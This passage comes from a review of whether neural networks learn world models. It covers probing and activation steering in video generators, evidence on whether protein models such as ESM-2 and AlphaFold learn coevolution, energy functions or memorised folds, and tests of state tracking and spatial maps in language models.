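So the generators' layers make the distinction easier to read. The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less clear, because the researchers averaged the probe scores over all layers, which lowers the score of a network that concentrates the information in a few. Each clip contains the evidence that something impossible happened, but a linear probe can't extract it from the compressed form, so it scores 50%. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) describes a way to measure how much the activations add, by comparing a probe on a baseline representation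 with a probe on both the baseline and the activations.

A label of "possible" or "impossible" also doesn't give the position or speed of any object, so it can't show whether the model would predict the next moment correctly. Esmati and colleagues report that their probes can decode quantitative variables too, using clips from the simulator that Kang and colleagues built.

For a causal test, they added noise to one block of layers at a time while the model generated a video, then used the probes to score how implausible the result looked. This can locate blocks that matter, but noise that only spoils the picture could also make the video look less plausible.

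### Steering motion in video models

More targeted edits are meant to change one physical quantity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) steered the direction of motion represented in a video encoder. They trained a series of linear probes for direction, each at right angles to the earlier ones, and used them to push the activations towards a chosen angle. With 20 probes, the angle read by a new probe trained on separate data differed from the target by 11.9 degrees on average. With one to five probes, the average error stayed above 50 degrees.

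Direction therefore seems to be spread over many dimensions, and an experimenter who edited only the first one might wrongly conclude that direction has no effect on the network's output. The separate probe is a sensible check that the edit didn't just change the output of the probes used to make it. But its input is the same activations that the researchers edited, so the result doesn't show that the new direction affected any later prediction.

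This weakness is more serious in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026), which tested VideoMAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches of video. Alam trained a probe at layer 5 to judge whether a clip was physically possible, and it was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the probe's own direction to the activations raised the estimated probability that a clip was impossible to 1, and reversing the sign lowered it to 0.

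The same probe measured the outcome, and adding enough of a probe's direction to its input will always raise its score, whether or not the model uses that direction. Edits at layers 6 to 11 could not affect a probe at layer 5, so Alam's finding that they had no effect doesn't show that the relevant representation lies earlier. The probe at the first layer was right 69.8% of the time, which is a reason to doubt that the information emerges at layer 5. The experiment doesn't establish that VideoMAE uses a representation of physics, and it didn't edit a physical variable such as speed or mass.

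*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) uses a fairer test, which measures the effect on the video itself. The researchers generate clips of a rolling ball from fixed random seeds and keep only the seeds for which the ball normally rolls left. They then push the activations towards "right" during the early, noisy part of generation and count how often the ball changes direction. Because the seed is the same, a reversal must come from the edit. Pushing along the probe's direction reversed the ball far more often than the control did, and more often than asking for rightward motion in the text prompt.

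An observer can tell by eye whether a ball in a generated video moves left or right. Checking anything finer, such as how far the ball should roll or what it should do when it hits a wall, would require its mass and friction, which have no true values for a ball that exists only in the video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, argues that progress needs data with controlled changes, including pairs of scenes that differ by one physical edit. A simulator can render such pairs as video, which would give a video model an exact answer to match.

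## Protein structure, where the outcome is known but the mechanism only in part

Proteins fold according to physical laws, but the full calculation usually takes too long to run, so most of the known facts come from laboratories. Experimenters can't routinely rerun a protein's folding with one detail changed, as they can with a simulated collision.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue, and the order of the residues is the protein's sequence. Most chains fold into a particular shape, known as the protein's structure or fold. Two residues are in contact if they are close together in the folded shape, even if they are far apart along the chain. Researchers usually require the residues' central carbon atoms to be within 8 or 10 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre).

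Laboratories have worked out the structures of more than 100,000 protein chains, so the outcome of folding is often known. How a chain folds is much less clear. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. It couldn't try them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second, a puzzle known as Levinthal's paradox. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) describes the usual answer, an energy landscape that gives every shape a free energy. The landscape resembles a funnel, and the chain drifts down it towards the folded state at the bottom. In a rival account, small units called foldons form one after another along a more definite route.

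Biologists can use evolution to infer which residues touch in a folded protein, without modeling any physics. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and touches residue 75, which has a negative one. A mutation that makes residue 20 negative weakens the fold, because the two charges now repel each other, but a second mutation that makes residue 75 positive repairs it. Related proteins in other species will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these two positions, in either order. This pattern is called coevolution, and biologists detect it by lining up related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment and looking for positions that vary together.

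### Three things a model could have learned

AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and an alignment of related sequences. In CASP14, a 2020 contest in structure prediction, it was far more accurate than earlier systems. ESMFold needs only the protein's own sequence. It is built on ESM-2, a protein language model trained to fill in hidden residues. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that there is still no complete mechanistic explanation of why AlphaFold 2 works so well. A model could predict structures from one or more of the following.

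| What the model may have learned | Facts to check it against | Cost of those facts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution: which residues vary together | alignments of related sequences, solved structures | low, since public databases hold both |
| An energy function: which structures suit a sequence | wrong structures of solved proteins, mutation and binding experiments, simulations | low for wrong structures, high for new experiments |
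| The folding path: the order in which parts of the chain come together | laboratory evidence of intermediate shapes, simulations | high, and available for few proteins |

A model that had learned only coevolution would do well on proteins with thousands of known relatives and badly on those with none. A model with a good energy function could recognise the right structure but might be unable to find it among the other possible structures. Neither model would need information about the folding path.

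The simulations in the table use molecular dynamics, which computes the motion of every atom in tiny time steps. According to *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, following a protein from one fold to another this way takes too much computation unless both folds are already known.

The "emergent" and "learned" conditions affect the two types of network differently. AlphaFold is trained to predict structure, so a probe that finds the distances between residues in its last layers mostly repeats its output. ESM-2 outputs only probabilities for hidden residues and was trained on sequences without structures, so contacts in its activations aren't a copy of its target. But its training sequences contain information about contacts, just as word counts contain information about geography. The right baseline for ESM-2 is therefore the contact information that simple statistics can extract from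 a sequence alignment.

### Contacts from a single sequence

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They considered three explanations for how ESM-2 finds contacts. It might have learned the physics of folding. It might store a separate set of coevolution statistics for each protein family. Or it might store statistics for many pairs of short fragments that tend to touch, and reuse them across families.

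Researchers read contacts from ESM-2 without training a probe by changing each residue in a sequence to each of the 20 amino acids in turn and recording how the model's predictions changed at every position. A protein of 256 residues requires 5,120 versions of the sequence. If changing residue 20 strongly affects the prediction for residue 75, the two probably touch. Applying the same procedure to a standard linear model of an alignment returns that model's own weights, so the results from the two models can be compared directly.

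The test covered 1,431 proteins and scored only each method's most confident predictions of contacts between residues more than 24 places apart. The linear model, fitted to an alignment for each protein, was right 67% of the time, and the method based on ESM-2's predictions 80%. A small network trained on known structures to predict contacts from ESM-2's attention reached 87%.

ESM-2 therefore does better than a linear model of one protein family, but not necessarily because it has learned physics. The linear model can't estimate the effect of a pair of amino acids that never occur together at two given positions in the alignment. ESM-2 gives an estimate for every pair, perhaps based on similar fragments in other proteins.

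Zhang and colleagues then tested how much of a protein ESM-2 needs to see to predict contacts. They hid everything except two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed more. Revealing the residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing random ones. If ESM-2 first had to recognise the whole family, residues from anywhere in the protein should help about equally. With about 16 extra residues on each side, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts between segments that were close together in the chain, and it needed 22 to 30 for pairs farther apart.

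The change was often sudden. In SusD, a protein that binds starch, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when it had 13 neighbouring residues on each side, and the full contact when it had 14. A single added residue produced more than half of the possible gain in 82% of the nearby pairs that reached recovery. This looks more like recognising a stored fragment than calculating forces, which would normally change the prediction more gradually. But Zhang and colleagues don't rule out that ESM-2 also stores whole folds, since a continuous stretch of sequence might be enough to identify the protein.

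Their storage estimate also supports the fragment explanation. A protein family with an average length of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair needs 400 numbers, one for each combination of two amino acids. Storing every pair for about 20,000 families would take 261 billion numbers, while storing only the roughly 512 likely contacts per family would take about 4 billion. That is close to the roughly 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 largely stops improving, and sharing fragments between families would reduce the total further.

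Some of the evidence that these models have not learned the physics of folding comes from 18 protein isoforms, variants that lack a piece of the normal chain. One variant of myoglobin lacks two helices that normally cover a greasy cleft. Without them, the cleft would be exposed to water, and the rest of the protein would probably not hold its shape. Yet AlphaFold 2, OmegaFold and ESMFold predicted that the rest would keep almost the same shape as in the complete protein, with average deviations of 0.49, 1.01 and 0.81 ångströms.

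Zhang and colleagues acknowledge having no laboratory measurements of these isoforms' shapes, so the answer they treat as correct is a well-founded expectation. ESM-2 is also more accurate on proteins with many relatives in its training data, and they argue that a model that had learned physics wouldn't be. This argument is less persuasive, because a network that had learned physics imperfectly from examples could also do better on familiar proteins.

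The word "evolutionary" also needs care. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* distinguishes predicting which residues are likely in a given context from inferring how sequences are related by descent. Zhang and colleagues' results support only the claim that ESM-2 predicts likely residues from context.

### An energy function for ranking structures

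AlphaFold 2 receives an alignment as input, so its use of coevolution is unsurprising. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* that it has also learned an energy function. In their account, the network uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape, and its later stages refine that shape by lowering its energy under the learned function.

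They tested this by withholding the alignment. AlphaFold 2 also accepts the structures of related proteins as templates, so they gave it the real sequence with a decoy as the template. The decoys were candidate structures of varying quality. They removed each decoy's sequence and most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids) so that these couldn't be used to identify the protein it came from. They then ranked the decoys by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence scores by the similarity between each decoy and the output structure.

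The first test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. Similarity to the true structure runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation with the decoys' true quality | Similarity of the top-ranked decoy to the true structure |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, no alignment | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 | 0.901 |

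AlphaFold's own predictions without a template or an alignment were poor, with an average similarity of 0.408. So it could identify good structures that it couldn't generate by itself. Roney and Ovchinnikov then used one copy of AlphaFold to propose structures and another to score them, which produced clearly better predictions for 50 of 123 proteins. AlphaFold's scores also beat every method entered in CASP14's contest for judging structures.

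The researchers use "energy" to mean a function that has its best value near the true structure and roughly follows how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. They don't claim that it equals the thermodynamic free energy. AlphaFold's designers trained it to output these scores as estimates of its own accuracy, but it is surprising that the estimates work without an alignment on structures from other sources. The evidence is behavioural, because no one in this experiment located the energy function in the activations or edited it.

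Memorization could explain some of the result. A network that had stored a protein's fold, but couldn't retrieve it from the sequence alone, might still give a higher score to a decoy that resembled that fold. The CASP14 proteins were meant as a new sample, but a new protein can have a fold that was already in the training data.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins have two stable structures and switch between them, for example when they bind a partner or the temperature changes. A model with an accurate energy function should give both structures good scores, while a model that only matches sequences to stored folds might find just one.

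Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, collected 92 of these fold switchers. Both structures of all 92 were in the training set of OpenFold, a close copy of AlphaFold 2, so they were probably in AlphaFold's too. The researchers generated more than 280,000 structures with several versions of AlphaFold and two methods designed to produce more varied predictions. The results included both folds of 32 proteins. AF-cluster, which splits the alignment into groups of similar sequences, produced both folds for 18 proteins, the most of any method. The researchers generated about 280,000 more structures for seven proteins whose second structure was not available when AlphaFold was trained, with one success, on the protein most similar to a known switcher.

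They also repeated Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking test on 76 fold switchers, using each protein's two real structures as the candidates. AlphaFold ranked the more stable structure higher 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

This result doesn't contradict Roney and Ovchinnikov's, since they claimed only that the function has an optimum near the true structure. Telling a correct structure from thousands of flawed ones takes less precision than comparing two correct ones. The choice of which structure to call "more stable" was also partly a judgement, since it was often the one the protein has without a partner, and AlphaFold's score didn't account for partners. But the result is evidence against interpreting the function as a thermodynamic energy, which would have to rank two correct structures correctly by stability.

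*Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* takes an intermediate view, concluding that AlphaFold has learned an energy function that probably resembles the natural one only near its low points. AlphaFold's scores for how well other proteins bind to LC8 correlate with measured binding strengths. The paper also warns that pooling results from dissimilar proteins can make real correlations look random. This problem might apply to the 76 fold switchers.

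The best evidence for memorisation comes from RfaH, a bacterial protein. When the protein is inactive, one end is attached to the rest and forms a bundle of helices, but when the protein is active, that end forms flat strands. It also forms strands when laboratories produce it by itself. When Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold only the sequence of this end, with no alignment, all 25 predictions were helices. AlphaFold had probably memorised the helical shape from its training structures and reproduced it for the isolated end, where it is wrong.

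Given the full sequence and an alignment, AlphaFold first predicted strands, then switched to helices after feeding its output back through the network. A single pass on fresh copies of each alignment gave strands every time, so the helices didn't come from the alignment. This rules out the simplest coevolution account for this protein, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold memorises every fold it gets right.

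Researchers disagree about how AF-cluster, a method developed by Wayment-Steele and colleagues, finds second structures. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold predicted different structures of KaiB, a protein in bacterial clocks, when given different groups of similar sequences. For one KaiB variant, AlphaFold predicted that the usually less stable fold would be the stable one, and a laboratory experiment confirmed it. This is good evidence that the predictions can be useful, but it doesn't rule out other explanations of how they arise. *ColabFold predicts alternative protein structures from single sequences, coevolution unnecessary for AF-cluster* argues that AlphaFold can predict the second folds from a single sequence, which contains no coevolution. Chakravarty and colleagues also reproduced all the KaiB predictions from single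 sequences.

Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, used a more direct design. They tested CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's architecture but was trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers from six families. Removing structures from the training set is like removing all games that opened on C5 from the Othello training set. They concluded that AlphaFold 2 succeeded on fold-switched conformations because of its training set, though the title of the published version limits this to "some" fold switches.

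By contrast, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2* that alignments do contain signals for the second structures, hidden by noise, and that selecting the right sequences lets AlphaFold use them. Chakravarty and colleagues had similarly found coevolution for both folds in the alignments for 56 of the 92 fold switchers, but AlphaFold 2 missed the second fold in 35 of those 56. In those 35 cases the information was in the input, so the failure lay in how the network used it.

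AlphaFold's successes are also hard to explain with a pure lookup table. As *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) points out, AlphaFold 2 often comes close to experimental accuracy on proteins with no close relatives among the solved structures. It must combine what it learned in new ways, but it could do that with either reusable fragments or physics.

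### Altering a binding site against physical sense

Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict a protein's structure together with a smaller molecule bound to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models by making changes that should force the molecule out. Their main example was CDK2, a protein that holds the negatively charged molecule ATP in a pocket lined with positive charges.

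Researchers replaced all 11 residues that touch ATP in three ways. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove the attraction to ATP. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and hydrophobic, to fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. In a separate test, they attached methyl groups to glucose, one at a time, to block the bonds that hold it to another protein.

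Instead of relying only on chemical intuition, the researchers ran molecular dynamics simulations to estimate how likely each molecule was to stay bound.

| Change | Simulated chance of staying bound | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| CDK2, none | 0.61 | all place ATP correctly |
| CDK2, pocket of glycine | 0.42 | all keep ATP in place |
| CDK2, pocket of phenylalanine | 0.00 | two keep ATP in the pocket, the others shift it but stay nearby |
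| CDK2, pocket of dissimilar residues | 0.00 | all keep ATP in the pocket |
| Glucose, none | 0.91 | all find the right site |
| Glucose, one methyl group | 0.81 | three barely change, Chai-1 moves the glucose out |
| Glucose, two methyl groups | 0.06 | Chai-1 keeps it out, two others move it gradually over the series |

The simulations change how we should score some of these predictions. ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone after glycine replaces the side chains that held it, and the simulated chance of binding fell only from 0.61 to 0.42, so keeping ATP in the pocket is not clearly a mistake. Masters and colleagues praise Chai-1 for responding as expected to the first methyl group, yet in the simulation glucose usually stays bound after that change. The failures with phenylalanine and dissimilar residues are much clearer, because some of those predictions also had overlapping atoms.

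The problem extends beyond CDK2. Masters and colleagues applied the same three changes to 285 protein complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases it had predicted correctly before the changes, it still put the molecule in the same position afterwards. Three of the four models gave similar results on MEK1, a protein that none of the four had trained on.

The researchers suggest that the failures come partly from the input to the networks. The models look up an alignment and related structures for each protein, and after 11 changes in a long chain the search probably returns the same ones. Most of the input is then unchanged and still matches the original pocket. The tests show that the complete systems don't reliably follow physics, but a network given only the altered sequence might respond differently.

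Changes to the smaller molecule avoid this problem because they leave the protein's sequence unchanged. As Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative phosphates with more and more positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the pocket, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved it. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a 2026 benchmark of unaltered complexes, also found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity to the training data. So these models may have learned some rules about charge, but they often place the molecule in a familiar pocket despite those rules.

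### Edits inside the networks

All the tests so far changed the input, but Simon and Zou's *InterPLM* (2024) edits ESM-2's activations. It finds features in them with sparse autoencoders, as the maze experiments did. To steer the model, the researchers fix one feature at a chosen value and add back the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so that a poor reconstruction can't cause the effect. They then let ESM-2 finish its computation and measure how its probabilities for each residue change.

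For a well-known motif, such as a short pattern of residues that binds a metal, switching on the motif's feature should make its typical residues more likely, in roughly the proportions found in an alignment of proteins that have the motif. A match would show that ESM-2 uses the feature to predict sequences, but not that the protein would bind the metal.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to ESMFold's folding trunk, the part between ESM-2 and the final structure. The trunk keeps one set of activations for single residues and another for pairs. A language model labelled the features, and its labels for 91% of the pair features concerned geometry. The paper also traces how features influence one another, and known biochemistry supports about 73% of these links. The significance of that figure depends on how many randomly chosen links would also be supported.

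Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, ran the most complete set of interventions, on ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They studied two small motifs: the alpha helix, in which the chain winds into a coil, and the beta hairpin, in which it runs straight, turns sharply and runs back alongside itself. They copied the model's activations for the hairpin region of one protein into the matching region of another protein that normally has two helices there, and also did the reverse. A standard program then classified the predicted structure.

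Copying both sets of activations throughout ESMFold's 48-block trunk produced the new motif in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. The researchers then used the successful cases to find where the trunk determines the motif. Copying the single-residue activations worked only in the first eight or so blocks, while copying the pair activations worked from about block 25 onwards, with a peak near block 35.

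They explain this by tracing a pathway that writes information about single residues into the pair activations. When they switched off this pathway in the early blocks, copying the single-residue activations almost never produced a hairpin. Switching it off after block 12 had no such effect, because the information was already in the pair activations. OpenFold and Boltz-1 showed the same overall order, although Boltz-1 transfers the information in its first four blocks.

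To find out what the activations contain, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones, which gave a "charge direction". They then pushed the activations of one helix towards positive and those of a neighbouring helix towards negative. In all three models, this sometimes turned the helices into a hairpin, mainly when done in the early blocks. As a control, they pushed both strands of existing hairpins towards the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms further apart.

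Both physics and coevolution could explain this result. Like charges repel, but facing strands in natural hairpins also often have opposite charges, and a model could learn that pattern without learning anything like a force. The experiment shows that charge influences the predicted structure in a sensible direction, but not whether this comes from knowledge of physics or of coevolution.

In the late blocks, linear probes could read the distance between two residues from the pair activations with an R² of about 0.9. Pushing the activations towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms, which is typical of facing strands, also produced hairpins. The probes' R² was low at the first block and rose through the trunk, so the trunk converts chemical information into geometry. This rise is more informative than the high score in the late blocks, where the distances are already nearly the output.

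Lu and colleagues also transplanted activations between models, after fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Late pair activations from OpenFold produced the new motif in ESMFold in up to about 15% of cases, and those from Boltz-1 in about 10%, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activations. The models seem to store geometry in similar ways, despite differences in their inputs and training.

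### Who can supply the answer after an edit

In Othello, an edited board has a definite list of legal moves. Lu and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new motif appears, but that motif isn't necessarily the correct answer. A piece of chain that forms a hairpin in one protein might not do so in another, because the surrounding residues also affect how it folds.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the residues themselves with those of the hairpin, without editing activations, and let ESMFold predict the structure of the new sequence. Hairpins appeared less often than with the activation edits. The researchers take this as a sign that the trunk's activations contain information that the raw sequence lacks. The difference also means that some successful edits probably produced structures that ESMFold wouldn't predict for the combined sequence.

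ESMFold also assigned low confidence to the edited structures, some of which had overlapping atoms or breaks in the chain. A search using a separate method found no sequences that would fold into these structures. If no real molecule corresponds to the edited activations, a laboratory has nothing to make and test.

The time and expense of testing also vary widely. All of Lu and colleagues' experiments took two to three weeks on one workstation with two graphics cards. Checking one prediction in a laboratory means producing the protein and determining its shape, which Chakravarty and colleagues describe as expensive and time-consuming. Simulations cost less, but they use approximate forces. In Masters and colleagues' simulation, ATP stayed in its natural pocket only 61% of the time.

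Reliable answers are easiest to get for changes that someone has already studied in a laboratory. The isolated end of RfaH is one example. Lu and colleagues suggest haemagglutinin as another. This protein on the influenza virus changes shape when its surroundings become more acidic and certain residues gain a positive charge. An experimenter could make the same change inside the model, along the charge direction, and compare the result with the known second shape. That would be a real counterfactual test of an internal edit, although the known shape might have been in the training data.

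Narrow claims are therefore testable now. Researchers can check a claim that a model represents a contact against solved structures, with alignment statistics as the baseline. For a hairpin, they can also check whether an edit changes the motif, but they can be certain of the correct answer for the edited protein only if a matching real protein exists. For a binding motif or pocket, mutation experiments or simulations can give the odds that a molecule stays bound after a change. All of these claims concern the final structure or its function.

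### The folding path

Testing whether a network has learned how a protein folds over time is much harder. The two stages that Lu and colleagues found are stages of the network's computation, and block 35 doesn't correspond to a later moment in a protein's folding. They note that hairpins in nature may also form in stages, with attractions between distant residues acting first and hydrogen bonds forming later. But a network that computes geometry from chemistry would almost have to start with the chemistry, whether or not it had learned how proteins fold. Roney and Ovchinnikov's idea of a network that moves downhill on an energy surface has the same limitation, because such a network could reach the right structure through shapes that a real chain never takes.

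A few proteins have known intermediate shapes. PimA, an enzyme from the tuberculosis bacterium, moves between two stable folds through two intermediates, which researchers identified with simulations and laboratory measurements. Chakravarty and colleagues searched about 1,400 structures that AF-cluster generated for PimA and found neither intermediate. One of AlphaFold's confident predictions for RfaH was a hybrid shape that could be mistaken for an intermediate, but it had a hairpin where the real intermediate tends to form a helix.

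These failures are evidence against the idea that unusual predictions are snapshots of a protein on its way between folds. They don't show whether the networks contain information about the path in some other form. Nobody has a full set of labels to train a probe for it. Biologists still disagree about whether proteins generally follow many routes down a funnel-shaped energy landscape or assemble foldons in a set order, so for most proteins an experimenter wouldn't know which path to look for.

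## General-purpose models, everyday text and newly built environments

Large language models learn from text about almost everything, and nobody has a list of the states that such text describes. In protein folding, by contrast, biologists agree on what a folding path would consist of, even though they disagree about how proteins fold.

### One passage, several states

Take a short everyday passage:

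> Helen hid the spare key under the flowerpot and left for work. At lunchtime her brother moved it to the shed. Helen got home at six, soaked, and realised that her own keys were still at the office.

Experimenters could reasonably describe the state of the same everyday story in different ways, and each description would give a probe different labels. One might record where everything is, with the spare key in the shed and Helen at the door. Another might add what people believe, because Helen will look under the flowerpot unless her brother has told her about the shed. A third might also include how cold she is and how well she gets on with the neighbours, since these could decide whether she breaks a window or rings their doorbell.

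There is no transition rule either. The second sentence determines where the key is, but not whether Helen's brother sent her a message about it.

Suppose an experimenter edits a model's activations so that the model represents the key as under the flowerpot again instead of in the shed. The next sentence probably shouldn't change, because Helen will look under the flowerpot in either case. The edit should matter one sentence later, when she finds the key or doesn't, but the writer could also have her brother turn up first. The experimenter can name a few continuations that should become less likely, but no program can compute the correct probabilities.

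Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, show how much such descriptions can differ. They asked five language models to turn written situations into formal games, listing the players, states, actions, chances and observations. These games are explicit world models that the language models write out, not their internal representations. On 11 open-ended situations, 10 of Claude Opus 5's games involved chance, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In another case, where a robot in Riyadh has to arrange seating for a dinner and the host and the venue want different things, Qwen's game had five possible endings and GPT's had two.

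The same thing happened with nine simple games for which the researchers had written a reference version. Of 135 attempts, 134 produced a working model, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Agreement with the reference varied more between games than between language models, so the researchers suspect that some games can reasonably be formalised in several ways. But some mismatches were errors. For example, Claude Opus 5 added bid levels that one game's description had ruled out.

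### Seating puzzles

One way around the problem is to test a small part of language that has definite states. Vafa and colleagues did this with logic puzzles in the same 2024 study that tested models on taxi rides. Three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats, and a language model receives statements such as "A is in seat 2" or "B is two seats away from C". The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. A new statement is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible.

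If the seats are in a row, these two example statements lead to the same state, because both put A in the middle and B and C at the ends, in either order. After either statement, a model that tracks the state should accept "C is in seat 3" as possible and reject "A is in seat 1".

The researchers could not access these models' token probabilities, which their taxi tests had used, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible and let it reason step by step before answering. To measure compression (whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state), they asked about five further statements for each pair of histories. A pair failed if the model's answers for the two histories differed on any of the five.

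| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

(The paper's text puts every compression score at 0.40 or below, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen.)

GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but was often inconsistent on the partly specified ones. Very rare errors can explain a low compression score for taxi routes, which involve thousands of tokens, but they can't explain GPT-4's score of 0.21 on the puzzles. If the five comparisons were independent, that score would mean GPT-4's answers matched on only about 73% of them. The partly specified puzzles are also harder, because the model has to consider several arrangements at once.

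These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from a different kind of test. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six newer models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, all as text, and asked for the complete final grid. A simulator computed the correct answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right 95% of the time after one event, but only 13% of the time after 64.

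Small errors can add up to a drop this steep. If each event had an independent 5% chance of causing a permanent mistake, only about 4% of the grids would be correct after 64 events. The comparison is rough because some events change only one cell and are probably easier than the rest. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect grids had no more than five wrong cells, so the model had usually tracked most of the state correctly.

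### Beakers, chests and keys

Those tests measure only a model's answers. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for the state of the described world inside two language models, BART and T5. They took versions already trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained them further on two narrow kinds of text. Alchemy consists of instructions people wrote for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player opens containers and picks things up.

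Suppose a chest contains only a key. The sentence "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty without mentioning the chest, so the player can't take an apple out of it next. The game's simulator records which facts are true at each point and which the player can't know yet. The researchers trained probes to label each fact as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of single entities, and of whole states, for which the probes got every fact right.

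| What the predictions come from | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, both kinds of training | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| T5, ordinary text only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Best network trained only on the narrow text | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Best network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
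| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

The Alchemy score of 75.5% is only 12.8 points above the 62.7% achieved by assuming that every beaker still has its original contents. In the second row, a T5 that had never trained on beakers or adventure games did almost as well on single entities as one that had, so much of the ability seems to come from ordinary text. Li and colleagues also edited the representations directly, and the generated text changed in predictable ways.

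*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a more precise edit, using lists of swaps between objects' locations. Two lists start with different swaps, so they lead to different states, but their second swaps are worded identically. The researchers copied activations from one list to the other only at this shared line, so the wording there could not explain any effect. When the model had to answer immediately, the edit could make it place an object where it was in the other list.

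In 40 cases where the edit had worked, the model was then allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. It reread the original list and worked out the original state again. This undid the edit, since a model that can reread its input doesn't need to rely on the state it has stored.

### Maps without moves

Geography also offers facts with definite answers. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on six datasets of places and of people, works or headlines with known dates. With the largest Llama-2 model, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Probes with a hidden layer did little better, which suggests that the geographical information probes can find is mostly represented linearly.

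The researchers worried that the model might represent only which country each place is in, and that the probe might be supplying the countries' coordinates. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This was 7.1% normally and 16.4% for places in the left-out countries, compared with 50% for random guessing.

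The probe tended to get the direction of a missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, since the model might also group places by larger regions. Barenholtz later left out whole continents and found that the probes did worse than guessing the average position. The two results are compatible, since a probe can perhaps place Portugal from its similarities to Spain but has much less information when all of Europe is missing.

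Even a perfect map would lack a transition rule, because cities don't move. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their representations aren't a "dynamic causal world model". We could also compute only some of the consequences of editing the map. Moving Lyon 500 kilometres east would put it in northern Italy. We could calculate its new distance from Milan, but nothing determines whether its inhabitants should now speak Italian.

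### Environments that a model hasn't met

Another drawback of everyday subjects is that a model may have seen the test questions, or many like them, in its training data. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes a test of three commercial models on constructing finite automata. The models answered every textbook question about automata correctly and solved between 84% and 90% of the familiar construction problems, but their accuracy on unseen problems was 30 to 64 percentage points lower. Some of the drop may be because the unseen problems were harder, but the results on familiar problems clearly overstated the models' ability.

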